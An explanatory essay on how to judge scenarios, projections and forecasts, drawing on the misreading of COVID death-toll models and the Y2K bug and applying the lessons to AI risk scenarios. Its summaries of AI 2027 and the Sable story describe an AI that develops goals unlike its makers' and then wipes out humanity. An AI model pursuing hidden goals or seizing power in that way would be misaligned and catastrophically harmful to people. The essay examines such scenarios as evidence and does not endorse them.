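# What the misreading of COVID scenarios teaches authors of AI risk scenarios

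## What does an AI risk scenario claim?

An AI risk scenario describes how artificial intelligence might develop and what harm might result. Researchers write these scenarios to find gaps in their own reasoning, to test policies, and to reach readers who would not be moved by an abstract argument. Most concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as human experts across nearly all cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at all of them. Only some give dates and probabilities.

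Epidemiologists write scenarios too, and the COVID-19 pandemic brought theirs to a mass audience. The best known is *Report 9*, which Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020. They calculated that roughly 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States would die if governments took no control measures and people did not change their behaviour on their own, which they called unlikely. Governments did act, and fewer people died. In *Mathematical modelling for pandemic preparedness in Canada*, Ogden, Acheson and colleagues (2024) write that some journalists, politicians and members of the public mistook early scenarios of this kind for forecasts and then decided that the modelling was wrong.

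*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which a company builds superintelligence around the end of 2027. Before that year began, newspapers reported that the lead author had pushed back his predicted date for the end of humanity. His group, the AI Futures Project, protested in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that they had never been confident of the 2027 date.

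The two complaints sound alike but deserve different answers. Ferguson and colleagues calculated a death toll for a world they did not expect, so a lower toll in a world with lockdowns does not by itself show that they were wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues described a world close to the one they expected. If AI in 2027 looks nothing like their story, that is some evidence against them, though the strength of that evidence depends on details that the headlines left out.

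### Conditions, scenarios, projections and forecasts

A *condition* is an assumption on which a scenario or a probability depends. "No control measures" was one condition behind the figure of 510,000. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated when AI will be able to take over coding at the leading AI company. Their condition was that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

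A *scenario* describes what could happen if stated conditions hold, with or without a probability attached. For example, it might describe an epidemic that spreads through Great Britain while everyone carries on as usual, or a world in which AI developers run out of good training data and investors lose interest.

A *projection* is a model's output for one scenario. For the unchecked epidemic, Ferguson and colleagues assumed that each infected person at first infects 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people die. In their simulation, 81% of the population was infected and 510,000 people died. Lifland and colleagues offer an AI projection simple enough to redo by hand. Kokotajlo's middle estimate is that AI already makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months. He guesses that a company could do without human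 programmers once the speed-up reaches about 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028 if the doubling time holds. But after also weighing other methods, Kokotajlo gave even odds that the milestone would come by November 2027.

A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, and it has to allow for every way the conditions might turn out. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) points out that forecasters also make assumptions, for instance about policy or behaviour, but include their uncertainty about those assumptions in the forecast. The paper also describes how to turn projections into a forecast by choosing scenarios that cover the important uncertainties, giving each scenario a probability, and combining the projections.

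Suppose that a modeller in March 2020 had given a 5% chance to no response at all (510,000 deaths), 35% to the milder measures that Ferguson and colleagues thought might halve the toll (255,000), and 60% to a strict lockdown with 50,000 deaths. Only the first two tolls come from Report 9. The weighted average is about 145,000. If the modeller then becomes nearly sure of a lockdown, the average drops towards 50,000, while the projection for "no response" stays at 510,000. (A proper forecast would give the whole spread of outcomes and not just the average.)

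Kokotajlo's view in April 2025 that AGI had even odds of arriving by 2028 was a forecast in this sense, since AI Futures Project presents it as a view of what will happen in the world. The August 2026 dates express conditional probabilities, which are the probabilities of an outcome given that a stated condition holds. Here the condition is that development goes as fast as it can, so a treaty that slowed development would leave the dates untested.

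Modelers publish projections for conditions that will probably never occur because those projections answer a question that decision-makers have. Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, concede that models that simulate transmission are notoriously poor at forecasting, since the real world soon departs from their assumptions. The same models do well on questions such as how bad an outbreak might get if nobody intervenes.

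Scenario projections are hard to check. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025) addresses this difficulty. When modellers project several scenarios, at most one set of assumptions comes true, and probably none does exactly, so nobody can observe what would have happened under the assumptions that didn't come true.

A reader also cannot rely on the words to tell a projection from a forecast. At the workshop reported in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College reserved "projection" for an extrapolation in which present conditions stay constant and "scenario" for one in which they change. Ferguson and colleagues introduced their figure of 510,000 deaths with "we would predict". The AI 2027 website describes it as "a research-backed AI scenario forecast", which combines two of the terms. It is safer to look for the condition a claim depends on, and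 then ask whether the authors expected it to hold.

### AI 2027: a best guess with a date

"AI 2027", by Kokotajlo and colleagues, begins in mid-2025 with unreliable AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its models to speed up its own research. In early 2027 its AI is close to automating all coding, and China steals the model. Over the following year the AI improves itself to superintelligence, and evidence grows that its goals differ from its makers'. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI and succeeds in making a superintelligence that shares its makers' goals.

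*AI 2027* describes its scenario as a best guess and gives predictive accuracy as its goal, so its authors cannot use the defence available to Ferguson and colleagues. But they were not equally confident in every part of it. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI podcast, that they tried to write what they thought most likely on the main points, such as the timing, the AI's misalignment and the government's involvement. They then added details they knew to be improbable. He put the probability of the particular goals that the AI acquires in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%.

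He also explained that a scenario made up of the most likely event of each month would be a poor guess, because it would leave out surprises. If each month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary, an author who always picks the most likely outcome will never include such an event. But the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

If the theft or the vote in its story went differently, that would count very little against AI 2027. Much slower progress than the story describes would count for more, and so would a long gap between the automation of coding and superintelligence, which AI 2027 places about a year apart. If superintelligent AI turned out to share its makers' goals without any special effort, the central warning would be in doubt. The two endings make it harder to say what would count against the scenario, because its authors thought both plausible.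 Lifland recalled a worry that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

And the date? Here a reader needs two terms from statistics. The *mode* is the single most likely year. The *median* is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Take an invented forecast for the arrival of AGI:

| Year | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
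| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| Later or never | 47% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, which has 20%, more than any other year. The median is 2030, when the running total passes 50%. Someone with this view can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year for AGI and still give an 80% chance that it will not arrive that year.

If 2027 then passes without AGI, that is weak evidence against the forecaster. If a sceptic had given 2027 only 2%, the odds shift in the sceptic's favour by a factor of 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2. The forecaster's median also moves later, even without any other news. The years 2028 to 2030 hold only 33 of the remaining 80 percentage points, which is less than half, so the median now falls after 2030.

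A note added to AI 2027 in November 2025 explains that 2027 was its authors' most likely year (the mode) for AGI at publication, and that their medians were later. AI Futures Project gives their April 2025 medians as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

### The Sable story: one path among many

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would kill all of humanity. Its second part is a story. A company called Galvanic trains a model called Sable, which works on a large set of mathematics problems and, by a long route that includes a global pandemic, brings about human extinction. (The makers of a video retelling mention the problems and the pandemic in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.)

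Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the story is a prediction. Their online notes, *Resources for Part II*, explain that each choice in a plot may look plausible alone, but a few of them together make the whole path improbable. For example, a path of ten steps, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of happening. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it when many routes lead there.

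The story supports the weaker of two claims, that at least one path to extinction exists. A critic can attack this claim by showing that some necessary step could not happen, but events taking a different course would not refute it. No single story could establish the far stronger claim that nearly all paths end in extinction. *Why did you pick this setup?* seems to agree, as it leaves the case for that claim to the arguments in the first part of the book, chiefly that AI is hard to align (to give the goals its makers intend) and that a superhuman AI would be very powerful.

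The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* charges that the book's thesis can't be falsified, and objects that the book offers vague theoretical arguments and parables where a reader would expect evidence. The thesis would be proved false if somebody built superhuman AI and people survived. But the essay has a point about timing, because that test would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build it. If nobody builds it, the thesis goes untested, since it only predicts what happens if somebody does. For now, critics can fairly challenge the premises. Good evidence that alignment is easy, or that very capable AI would remain weak in the physical world, would already count against the book.

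### A set of alternatives

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, takes a different approach, with five scenarios that each have two endings. In "Plateau", good training data runs short, AI agents keep failing at long tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly and funding dries up. In "Big AI", a few companies dominate the market with capable agents. Each scenario opens with a list of its baseline assumptions, so readers don't have to infer them from the plot. *AI Scenarios 2030*, by the British government's science office (GO-Science), uses a similar method for its five futures.

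The researchers at the Centre for Future Generations describe their scenarios as "not predictive" and attach no probabilities to them. They defined each possible future by its answers to nine yes-or-no questions, most of which have a measurable threshold. For example, automated AI research counts as achieved once AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. The team discarded those of the 512 possible combinations of answers that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest.

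At most one of the ten endings could come true, so it would not count against the set if Plateau did not. It would count against the set if a future that the team ruled out came true. They dismissed as unrealistic an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research. If both governments launch projects of more than 10 billion dollars to win such a race while AI still speeds up research less than threefold, the team was wrong. They also left out a world in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. They gave relevance to policy as the reason and said that they did not consider this world unlikely, so they would not be wrong if it came about.

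One of the key takeaways is an ordinary forecast that a future without disruption from AI is unlikely. A decade without such disruption would be evidence against it.

### AI 2040: a recommended path

In July 2026, most of the team behind AI 2027, with two new co-authors, published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of what they think *should* happen. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. AI companies open their research to inspection, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to the group's launch announcement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this storyline if the two governments had not intervened. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), Thomas Larsen, the first author, calls such scenarios prescriptive rather than predictive.

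The authors do not expect governments to adopt the plan, so a 2029 without an agreement would not prove them wrong. But they do count the effects they depict after adoption as predictions. If governments signed such a deal and it soon collapsed, or secret projects overtook the public ones, the scenario would have failed by the authors' own standard. Readers can also look for flaws in the plan now. The authors wrote it out in detail partly to make hidden contradictions and side effects easier to find, and any serious one is an argument against the recommendation.

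The introduction also contains an ordinary forecast that AI companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. If the companies keep trying and have not succeeded by the summer of 2036, that will count against the forecast, whether or not anyone adopted Plan A.

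## Why were COVID scenarios judged as failed predictions?

Ferguson and colleagues wrote Report 9 to compare policies, and its figure of 510,000 British deaths was one of dozens. Within months it was the only one many people remembered, and they remembered it as a failed prediction, largely because they dropped the condition "if nobody does anything". But some critics graded the scenarios that came closer to what governments did, and their criticism is harder to rebut.

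### What Report 9 calculated

Ferguson and colleagues adapted a simulation they had built for influenza. Its simulated people live in households, go to school or work, and meet others in the wider community. The modellers changed how often these people met, then counted the deaths. The results depend heavily on R0, the average number of people each infected person infects at the start of the epidemic, which the modellers set at 2.4 in the main runs.

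The projected death tolls for an unchecked epidemic, 510,000 in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, leave out anyone who would have died because the hospitals were full.

Other runs tested *mitigation*, which slows an epidemic but lets it continue until enough people are immune. The most effective version combined three measures: people with symptoms stay at home for a week, everyone in their household stays in for two weeks, and people over 70 cut most of their contacts. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that between half and three quarters of people would comply, depending on the measure, and that the measures would last three months (four for the over-70s). They estimated that about 250,000 people would die in Great Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the US, even if every patient could get treatment. Demand for intensive care would peak at eight times what hospitals could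 supply.

*Suppression* aims to make the epidemic shrink by getting each infected person to infect fewer than one other. In these runs, whenever weekly intensive-care cases pass a threshold, the whole population begins social distancing and schools and universities close. Both measures stop when cases fall to a quarter of the threshold, and the cycle repeats for two years. Isolation of the sick and household quarantine continue throughout. With all four measures, simulated deaths in Great Britain came to 8,700 for a threshold of 60 cases a week and 39,000 for a threshold of 400. With schools left open, they came to between 85,000 and 98,000. Even with all four measures, social distancing was in force for about three quarters of the two years.

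The headline death tolls also left out considerable uncertainty about how deadly the virus was. The estimated death rate of 0.9% had a 95% interval of 0.4% to 1.4%. Scaling the deaths in proportion would turn the figure of 510,000 into a range of about 230,000 to 790,000.

### How the condition got lost

Not all of the first headlines used the largest projected death toll. *UK starts social distancing after new model points to 260 000 potential deaths* (Mahase, 2020), a news story in the medical journal BMJ, led with the toll for mitigation because that was the policy the British government had been planning.

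The larger figures stayed in circulation longer, and people often repeated them without the condition attached to them. In June 2020, spiked's *Why is anyone still listening to Neil Ferguson?* referred to "wild predictions" that up to 500,000 people in Britain could die. TheBlaze, a conservative American outlet, reported that Ferguson had "falsely predicted" as many as 2 million American deaths, and compared this with the 108,000 recorded so far. Most American states had locked down by then. Academics have also left out the condition. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* (Thorén and Gerlee, 2024), a paper about how modellers handle uncertainty, says that the Imperial model "wildly exaggerated" outcomes such as daily deaths, but does not specify under which scenario.

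A second misreading began on 25 March 2020, two days after the prime minister announced a lockdown, when Ferguson gave evidence to MPs. The chair asked whether he had a projection of deaths. Ferguson replied that with a lockdown they would probably be "unlikely to exceed about 20,000", and he attributed this assessment to the report of 16 March (transcript, House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks*, 2020). TheBlaze announced that he had "drastically revised his estimates". But his view of the disease was the same, and he had only moved from one scenario to another because the government had changed its policy.

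Some journalists understood this at once. The Independent reported that the 20,000 figure was the original report's estimate for the policy Britain had since adopted. National Review, a conservative magazine, told its readers which columns of the report's tables to look at. Ferguson posted a clarification on 26 March, and two days later The Washington Times (2020) printed all three figures, each with its corresponding policy. Correct accounts were therefore easy to find within days, including in outlets whose readers were inclined to distrust Ferguson.

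Ferguson's evidence was easy to misread, though. In the same session he described a real revision. The health service had more than doubled its estimate of how many intensive-care beds it could add, which cut the shortfall under mitigation from eightfold to threefold. Report 9 also gave the figure of 20,000 weaker support than his answer implied. With an R0 of 2.4 and all four measures, the toll stays below 20,000 only if the government acts at one of the two lowest thresholds. At the higher thresholds it ranges from 24,000 to 39,000. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had been more careful when the measures were still proposals. According to The Herald, he told MPs that a toll below 20,000 would be a "good outcome".

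By November 2020, the figure of 500,000 was part of a widely shared graphic listing Ferguson's supposed failures. *Fact check* (The Ferret, 2020) examined the graphic, which also had him predicting 65,000 British deaths from swine flu in 2009, when 457 people died. The government had announced the 65,000 as a "reasonable worst-case" figure for planning, based on his modelling. For the human form of mad cow disease, another entry in the graphic, he had published a range of 50 to 50,000 deaths, wide enough to fit almost any outcome. The Ferret found no source for a third entry, 150,000 deaths from foot and mouth disease. Readers might take one dropped condition for a reporter's mistake, but a list of five looks like a record of failed predictions.

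The Ferret rated the graphic false, but its verdict describes the figures as upper limits and worst cases. That description is wrong for the 510,000 figure, which was the central result for the scenario without measures. The same scenario gave 550,000 with an R0 of 2.6.

### What an unrealistic scenario is for

Report 9 said that people would very probably change their behaviour without any order from the government. Ferguson's remark to the New Statesman in July 2020 that 500,000 deaths was "never really going to happen" was therefore consistent with the report, but it sounds like a confession to anyone who remembers the number as a prediction.

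The run with no measures served as a baseline. Ferguson and colleagues reported the effect of each mitigation policy as a percentage reduction in deaths from that run, so the claim that mitigation would halve deaths depends on it. In the model, closing schools and universities for three months cut deaths by only 2%, isolating people with symptoms cut them by 17%, and the best combination cut them by about 49%. The baseline is also the simplest run to reproduce and check, because it requires no guesses about who will obey which rule.

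The number that critics attacked most may not have been the one that settled the policy. Ferguson told the New Statesman that the government changed its mind because of the prospect of 250,000 deaths and an overwhelmed health service under mitigation, meaning every measure short of a lockdown. He was recalling events from four months earlier and was under attack, but the evidence from March 2020 agrees with his account. The BMJ had led with the estimated death toll under mitigation. Ferguson had also told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the modellers first looked for a way to avoid a year of lockdown. They gave up, "slightly reluctantly", when new data from Italy and Britain roughly doubled the expected need for intensive care and no version of mitigation looked bearable.

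An unrealistic baseline can still mislead, because the difference between 510,000 deaths and the actual toll includes lives saved by people who would have stayed at home without a lockdown. The Daily Economy's *The Failure of Imperial College Modeling Is Far Worse than We Knew* accuses the Imperial team of this kind of reasoning in its claim that lockdowns had saved millions of lives. (The publisher, the American Institute for Economic Research, or AIER, is a free-market advocacy body that opposed lockdowns.) Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell (2024) make a more measured complaint in *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*. They point out that when the Imperial team reassessed the first lockdown a year later, the team found a much smaller effect and explained the change by people acting before the rules came in. Successful precautions can make a danger look exaggerated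 (the "prevention paradox"), but the figure of 510,000 can't show how far that happened in Britain.

### Sweden and the scenarios closer to reality

Ten days after Report 9, the Imperial team published Report 12, *The Global Impact of COVID-19 and Strategies for Mitigation and Suppression* (Walker, Whittaker and colleagues, 2020), which covers 202 countries. The team wrote of its scenarios that "these are not predictions of what is likely to happen", because the outcome depended on what governments and their citizens did. This answers critics who judge the report by a scenario whose assumptions were not met, but not those who check a scenario against a country that behaved roughly as the scenario assumed.

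Critics usually cite Sweden because it never imposed a full lockdown. The Daily Economy took Sweden's scenario figures from a spreadsheet accompanying Report 12 and compared them with the 13,496 deaths Sweden had recorded by 26 March 2021. The first two rows below assume an R0 of 2.4, the lowest value in Report 12.

| Report 12 scenario for Sweden | Projected deaths | Projection divided by actual toll |
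|---|---|---|
| No measures | 66,393 | 4.9 |
| Mitigation: everyone reduces contacts | 30,434 | 2.3 |
| Mitigation: over-70s reduce contacts further | 16,192 to 33,878 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Suppression: 75% fewer contacts | 14,518 | 1.1 |

AIER's arithmetic is right, but it mislabels the second row "lockdowns" and so concludes that Imperial overestimated deaths under lockdown by 126%. That row shows the mitigation scenario, which Walker and colleagues defined as reducing contacts, by roughly 40% in most of their runs, without suppressing the virus. They compared their suppression measures, rather than mitigation, to those already in force in the worst-hit countries.

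Even with the label corrected, the projection was too high. Sweden did less than most of its neighbours and still had fewer than half the deaths projected in the general mitigation scenario. In comments TheBlaze quoted in June 2020, Ferguson said that Swedes had done a good deal of social distancing, which reduced transmission. That is plausible, and it would move Sweden towards the last row, where the projection was only 8% too high. But he gave this explanation after the deaths were known. If the number of deaths decides whether Sweden counts as mitigation or suppression, hardly any result could count against the model. A fair test would first measure how far Swedes cut their contacts and then choose the row, which is one way to separate error in the assumptions from error in the model.

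AIER is less careful with East Asia. It compares Taiwan's 10 deaths with the 179,828 that Imperial projected if no measures were taken, and reports an overestimate of nearly 1.8 million per cent. Taiwan had no national lockdown that year, but it closed its borders to most foreigners and quarantined contacts of the infected. The same table includes South Korea, although Ferguson had told MPs in March 2020 that the country relied on distancing and school closures as well as testing. Comparing these countries' deaths with a "no measures" projection repeats the mistake people made with the 510,000 deaths projected for Britain.

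The Daily Economy's *Imperial College Predicted Catastrophe in Every Country on Earth* makes a better argument. Even with the lowest R0, projected deaths under mitigation were higher than recorded deaths in every country, and at least twice as high in all but about 20. Many governments did more than mitigate, and some did not count a large share of their deaths, as Ferguson suspected of India and Nigeria. Still, projections that were all too high need an explanation, and those two reasons may not account for all of the errors.

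Critics often also cite a Swedish figure that did not come from Imperial. Thorén and Gerlee recount that researchers at Uppsala University built a similar simulation, which projected 90,000 Swedish deaths by 1 June 2020 if the existing measures continued. The measures did continue, and about 6,000 people died, so it failed even as a conditional projection. But spiked presented it as a failure of Ferguson's own model. When Viscount Ridley made the same claim in the House of Lords, Ferguson replied that the Uppsala team "did not use our model". This was true only in a narrow sense, since the team wrote that it had reimplemented his group's published framework.

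The failure of Uppsala's projection for Sweden does not refute Imperial's, although AIER links the two because Imperial's own spreadsheet gave Sweden up to 90,157 deaths. The totals nearly match, but Imperial's was for a country that did nothing, while Uppsala's was for Sweden as it was in April 2020.

### Too high or too low?

Britain's death toll does not fit either side's case well. Report 9's suppression simulations cover two years. Two years after the report, the UK's official count was a little over 160,000 deaths within 28 days of a positive test.

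| Report 9 scenario for Great Britain | Projected deaths | Projection divided by actual toll |
|---|---|---|
| No measures | 510,000 | 3.2 |
| Mitigation | 250,000 | 1.6 |
| Suppression, schools open | 85,000 to 98,000 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Suppression, all four measures | 8,700 to 39,000 | 0.05 to 0.24 |

A critic who judges Ferguson by the first row will call him an alarmist. Someone who judges him by the last row, or by the figure of 20,000 deaths he gave MPs, could accuse him of falsely reassuring people with a number eight times too low. Neither row describes what Britain did. The government relaxed its measures in the summer of 2020 and was slow to bring them back, and a more contagious variant emerged that autumn.

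But these later events can't explain the first wave. On 5 April 2020, Ferguson estimated about 7,000 to 20,000 deaths under the measures taken, according to Dawn's *UK coronavirus deaths could reach 7,000 to 20,000* (2020). The lockdown was already in force, so this was very close to a forecast. The official count passed 20,000 before the end of April and 40,000 by early June.

Ferguson himself blamed the delay in locking down. He told MPs in June that infections had been doubling every three to four days before the lockdown, so locking down a week earlier would have cut the final toll by at least half, The London Economic reported. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Bristol, expressed doubt in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to comments by Prof Neil Ferguson at House of Commons*, saying the claim seemed to assume exponential growth right up to the lockdown. If growth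 had already slowed, an earlier lockdown would have saved fewer lives than Ferguson claimed.

Another possible explanation for the miss, with some evidence behind it, is that the virus spread faster than Report 9 assumed. *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, a 2020 BMJ paper from the University of Edinburgh, reran Imperial's code with the data available in March and found that the model would have forecast the epidemic well if Ferguson and colleagues had started it with a reproduction number of about 3.5. The highest value in Report 9 was 2.6, though Report 12 had already moved to 3.0 because deaths across Europe were doubling every three days. A higher value makes the unchecked epidemic larger, so this correction would raise the notorious figure of 510,000 deaths.

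Scheuber and van Elsland of Imperial's press office announced that the study had confirmed the team's key projections, including that no mitigation policy would have kept deaths below 200,000. They quoted Graeme Ackland, one of the Edinburgh researchers, who called the model "remarkably accurate" with hindsight.

The Edinburgh team chose 3.5 already knowing how the first wave had gone, so its result is good evidence that the program could reproduce that wave but much weaker evidence that the March figures were sound. The result also can't be used to check the run with no measures, since no such epidemic took place. Streicher and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to London's reported cases up to 20 March 2020, and found that each infected person was probably infecting fewer than one other on average before the lockdown began. Londoners may already have changed their behaviour,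 which Report 9's baseline assumed they would not do, or the Imperial model may have been wrong about how the epidemic would have grown. Streicher and colleagues do not claim to know which.

### "It was only a worst case"

Defenders of pandemic modelling often say that critics mistook a worst case for a prediction. That is inaccurate for the 510,000 figure, and Streicher and colleagues think it is a poor excuse even where modellers did publish a range with a worst case at the top. Their first example is from July 2021, when England was about to lift its remaining restrictions. The government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) reported that hospital admissions would peak at between 100 and 10,000 a day. The peak was about 1,000, well within the range. But the range was too wide for a hospital manager to use, and Streicher and colleagues estimate that following SAGE's advice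 to prepare for the upper end would have meant 9,000 beds too many.

A wide range can be an honest report of how little is known, and narrowing it without new evidence would have hidden the uncertainty. Streicher and colleagues reply that SAGE gave no guidance about likelihood within the range. If 10,000 was a worst case, readers would expect the true figure to lie somewhere in the middle, and if the modellers expected something else, they should have said so. A manager who hears "worst case" also needs to know whether the chance of it is one in ten or one in a thousand.

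The excuse does not work for the Omicron variant. In December 2021 SAGE projected that deaths in England would peak at 600 to 6,000 a day if the government did not tighten its restrictions. The government did not tighten them, so the projection can be compared directly with what happened, and deaths peaked at 202 a day. Calling 6,000 a worst case does not explain why the bottom of the range was about three times the actual peak. Streicher and colleagues blame SAGE for leaving out milder possibilities that it had reason to consider. Omicron had already peaked in South Africa, where it was considerably milder than earlier variants, but SAGE dismissed this evidence in a sentence, on the grounds that the two countries differed in age, vaccination and much else. SAGE's upper figures also implied that 60% of hospital patients would die, although the share had fallen with each wave and was 16% in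 the previous one. At the time, Streicher scaled up the deaths in one South African province and calculated a worst case of about 295 a day for England.

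## If the disaster does not come, was the warning wrong?

SAGE could not claim that its Omicron warning had worked, because the government had not tightened its restrictions. More often, people do act on a warning. If no disaster follows, those who gave the warning can say that it worked, and their critics can say that it was never needed. The outcome fits both claims, so a reader has to know what people did about the danger and whether those actions could have made a difference.

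### Three names that people mix up

The original *prevention paradox*, described by the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose in 1981, concerns how cases of a disease are distributed across a population, not warnings or failed predictions. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* explains that most of the burden of a disease can fall on people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many more of them. The risk of Down's syndrome, for example, rises with the mother's age, but younger women have most of the affected babies because they have most of the babies. A health service that looks after only the people at highest risk will therefore miss most cases.

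The phrase took on another meaning in the spring of 2020. The virologist Christian Drosten said that Germany's intensive-care units were half empty because the country had tested early and widely and stopped the epidemic. CodeBlue, a health news site, quoted him as saying, "Now, what I call the 'prevention paradox' has set in." He meant that people saw the quiet hospitals and decided that the government had overreacted. Some writers merged the two meanings. *COVID-19*, a health-policy paper from July 2020, observed that people undervalue or resent prevention because its benefits are hidden, and called this "a modern-day example of Rose's prevention paradox". Drosten's idea is also known as the *preparedness paradox*, a clearer name because it avoids confusion with Rose's.

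A *self-defeating prediction* is one that fails because people acted on it. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall, its people repent, and the city survives. The prevention paradox, in Drosten's sense, is the mistake of concluding afterwards that there was never any danger. Either can occur without the other. A town that has always maintained its flood walls may come to think the river is harmless, although nobody predicted a flood.

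The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2020), in *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it*, called Report 9 a self-defeating prophecy because its frightening numbers led the British government to take measures that would keep them from coming true. He argued that critics of the lockdown should consider how many people would have died without it rather than the actual toll. He is right, although the lockdown left the figure of 510,000 untested rather than defeated. Boudry also conceded that the projections might have been wrong anyway, because of a bad assumption or a modelling error. His argument answers one bad objection to a warning but gives no reason to think the warning was correct.

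### What a quiet outcome is worth as evidence

When precautions usually work, the absence of a disaster is only weak evidence that the danger was imaginary. In an invented example, a reader thinks a danger is as likely to be real as imaginary, so out of 200 such cases, 100 are real and 100 are imaginary. All 100 imaginary dangers end without disaster. If precautions avert 90% of the real dangers, 90 of those end without disaster too. So 90 of the 190 cases without a disaster involved a real danger, which is about 47%, barely below the reader's initial 50%.

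Suppose that nobody took precautions, and that a real danger passes harmlessly only 20% of the time, by luck. Then 20 of the 120 quiet cases involved a real danger, and belief that the danger was real should fall to about 17%. A reader often doesn't know whether the precautions were effective. In the middle row of the table, the precautions are equally likely to avert 90% of real dangers or to make no difference.

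| Precautions | Chance that a real danger stays quiet | Belief after a quiet outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 90% | 47% |
| Perhaps effective, perhaps useless | 55% | 35% |
| None | 20% | 17% |

Boudry's title makes the same point, that the better people contain a danger, the less they learn about it. But belief falls in every row, so a quiet outcome never counts in favour of the warning. "The warning worked" is at best a reason to lower one's opinion of it only a little, and showing that the danger was real requires other evidence.

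The excuse that precautions worked also becomes less convincing each time it is used. Suppose a single theory leads to ten warnings, and the dangers are either all real or all unreal. Each time, people take precautions that would prevent a real disaster 90% of the time. If the dangers were real, the chance of ten quiet outcomes in a row would be only about 35% (0.9 to the tenth power), so belief that they are real should fall from 50% to about 26%.

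Anyone who says that a warning worked is placing the case in the top row, and should have evidence that the condition in the warning changed, for example that a government which had planned to do little did a lot. The change must also have been able to avert the harm, so it must have come early enough, been large enough and acted on the cause. This evidence shows only that the precautions would have worked on a real danger. Comparing places that did less helps to show whether the danger was real. If a similar place took no precautions and suffered, the danger was real. If that place was also unharmed, the 47% belief in the example drops to about 15%.

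Britain in 2020 easily passes the first part of the test. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* (Adiga, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2020) credits the Imperial model with leading both Britain and the United States to consider complete lockdowns. A lockdown acts on the cause by reducing the contacts through which a virus spreads, although infections in London may have begun to fall before the lockdown started. For comparison, Drosten pointed to New York and Spain, where hospitals had been far worse off than Germany's, while critics pointed to Sweden. A defender of the warning who cites only places that fared badly has not really carried out this part of the test.

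### The millennium bug

The same argument arose earlier over the millennium bug, or "Y2K". To save scarce memory, early programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers would read the year 2000 as 1900. Some people expected power cuts and failing banks, and others expected the end of civilisation. Governments and companies spent an estimated 300 to 500 billion dollars on repairs, though *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) calls that estimate poorly evidenced. Very little broke on 1 January 2000.

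Martyn Thomas had led the international Y2K services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, so he had an interest in the answer, but his best evidence doesn't depend on his judgement. Some organisations tested their systems by setting the clocks forward. In 1997 the carmaker Chrysler did this at a plant in Michigan, and the security system locked everyone in or out. In 1998 a Swedish utility tried it on a nuclear reactor's computers, which failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. These tests showed what unrepaired systems would have done, which a quiet New Year could not show. Some faults also remained. A program used by nine British hospitals began to miscalculate women's ages in January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

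The Australian economist John Quiggin was one of the few regular sceptics in his country's press before 2000. In *The Y2K scare* (2004) he argues that most of the money was wasted, and that in most cases people could have waited for a system to fail and then repaired it ("fix on failure"). His evidence is that nothing much happened to those who did less, including Italy and Germany, which a British business group had advised travellers to avoid for five weeks around the New Year. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe ignored the problem almost entirely, and so did many small businesses everywhere.

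Countries that neglected Y2K repairs did not suffer the predicted harm, which is a serious problem for the people who gave the warnings. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged that the estimated $100 billion America spent was justified, but admitted that the low level of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising".

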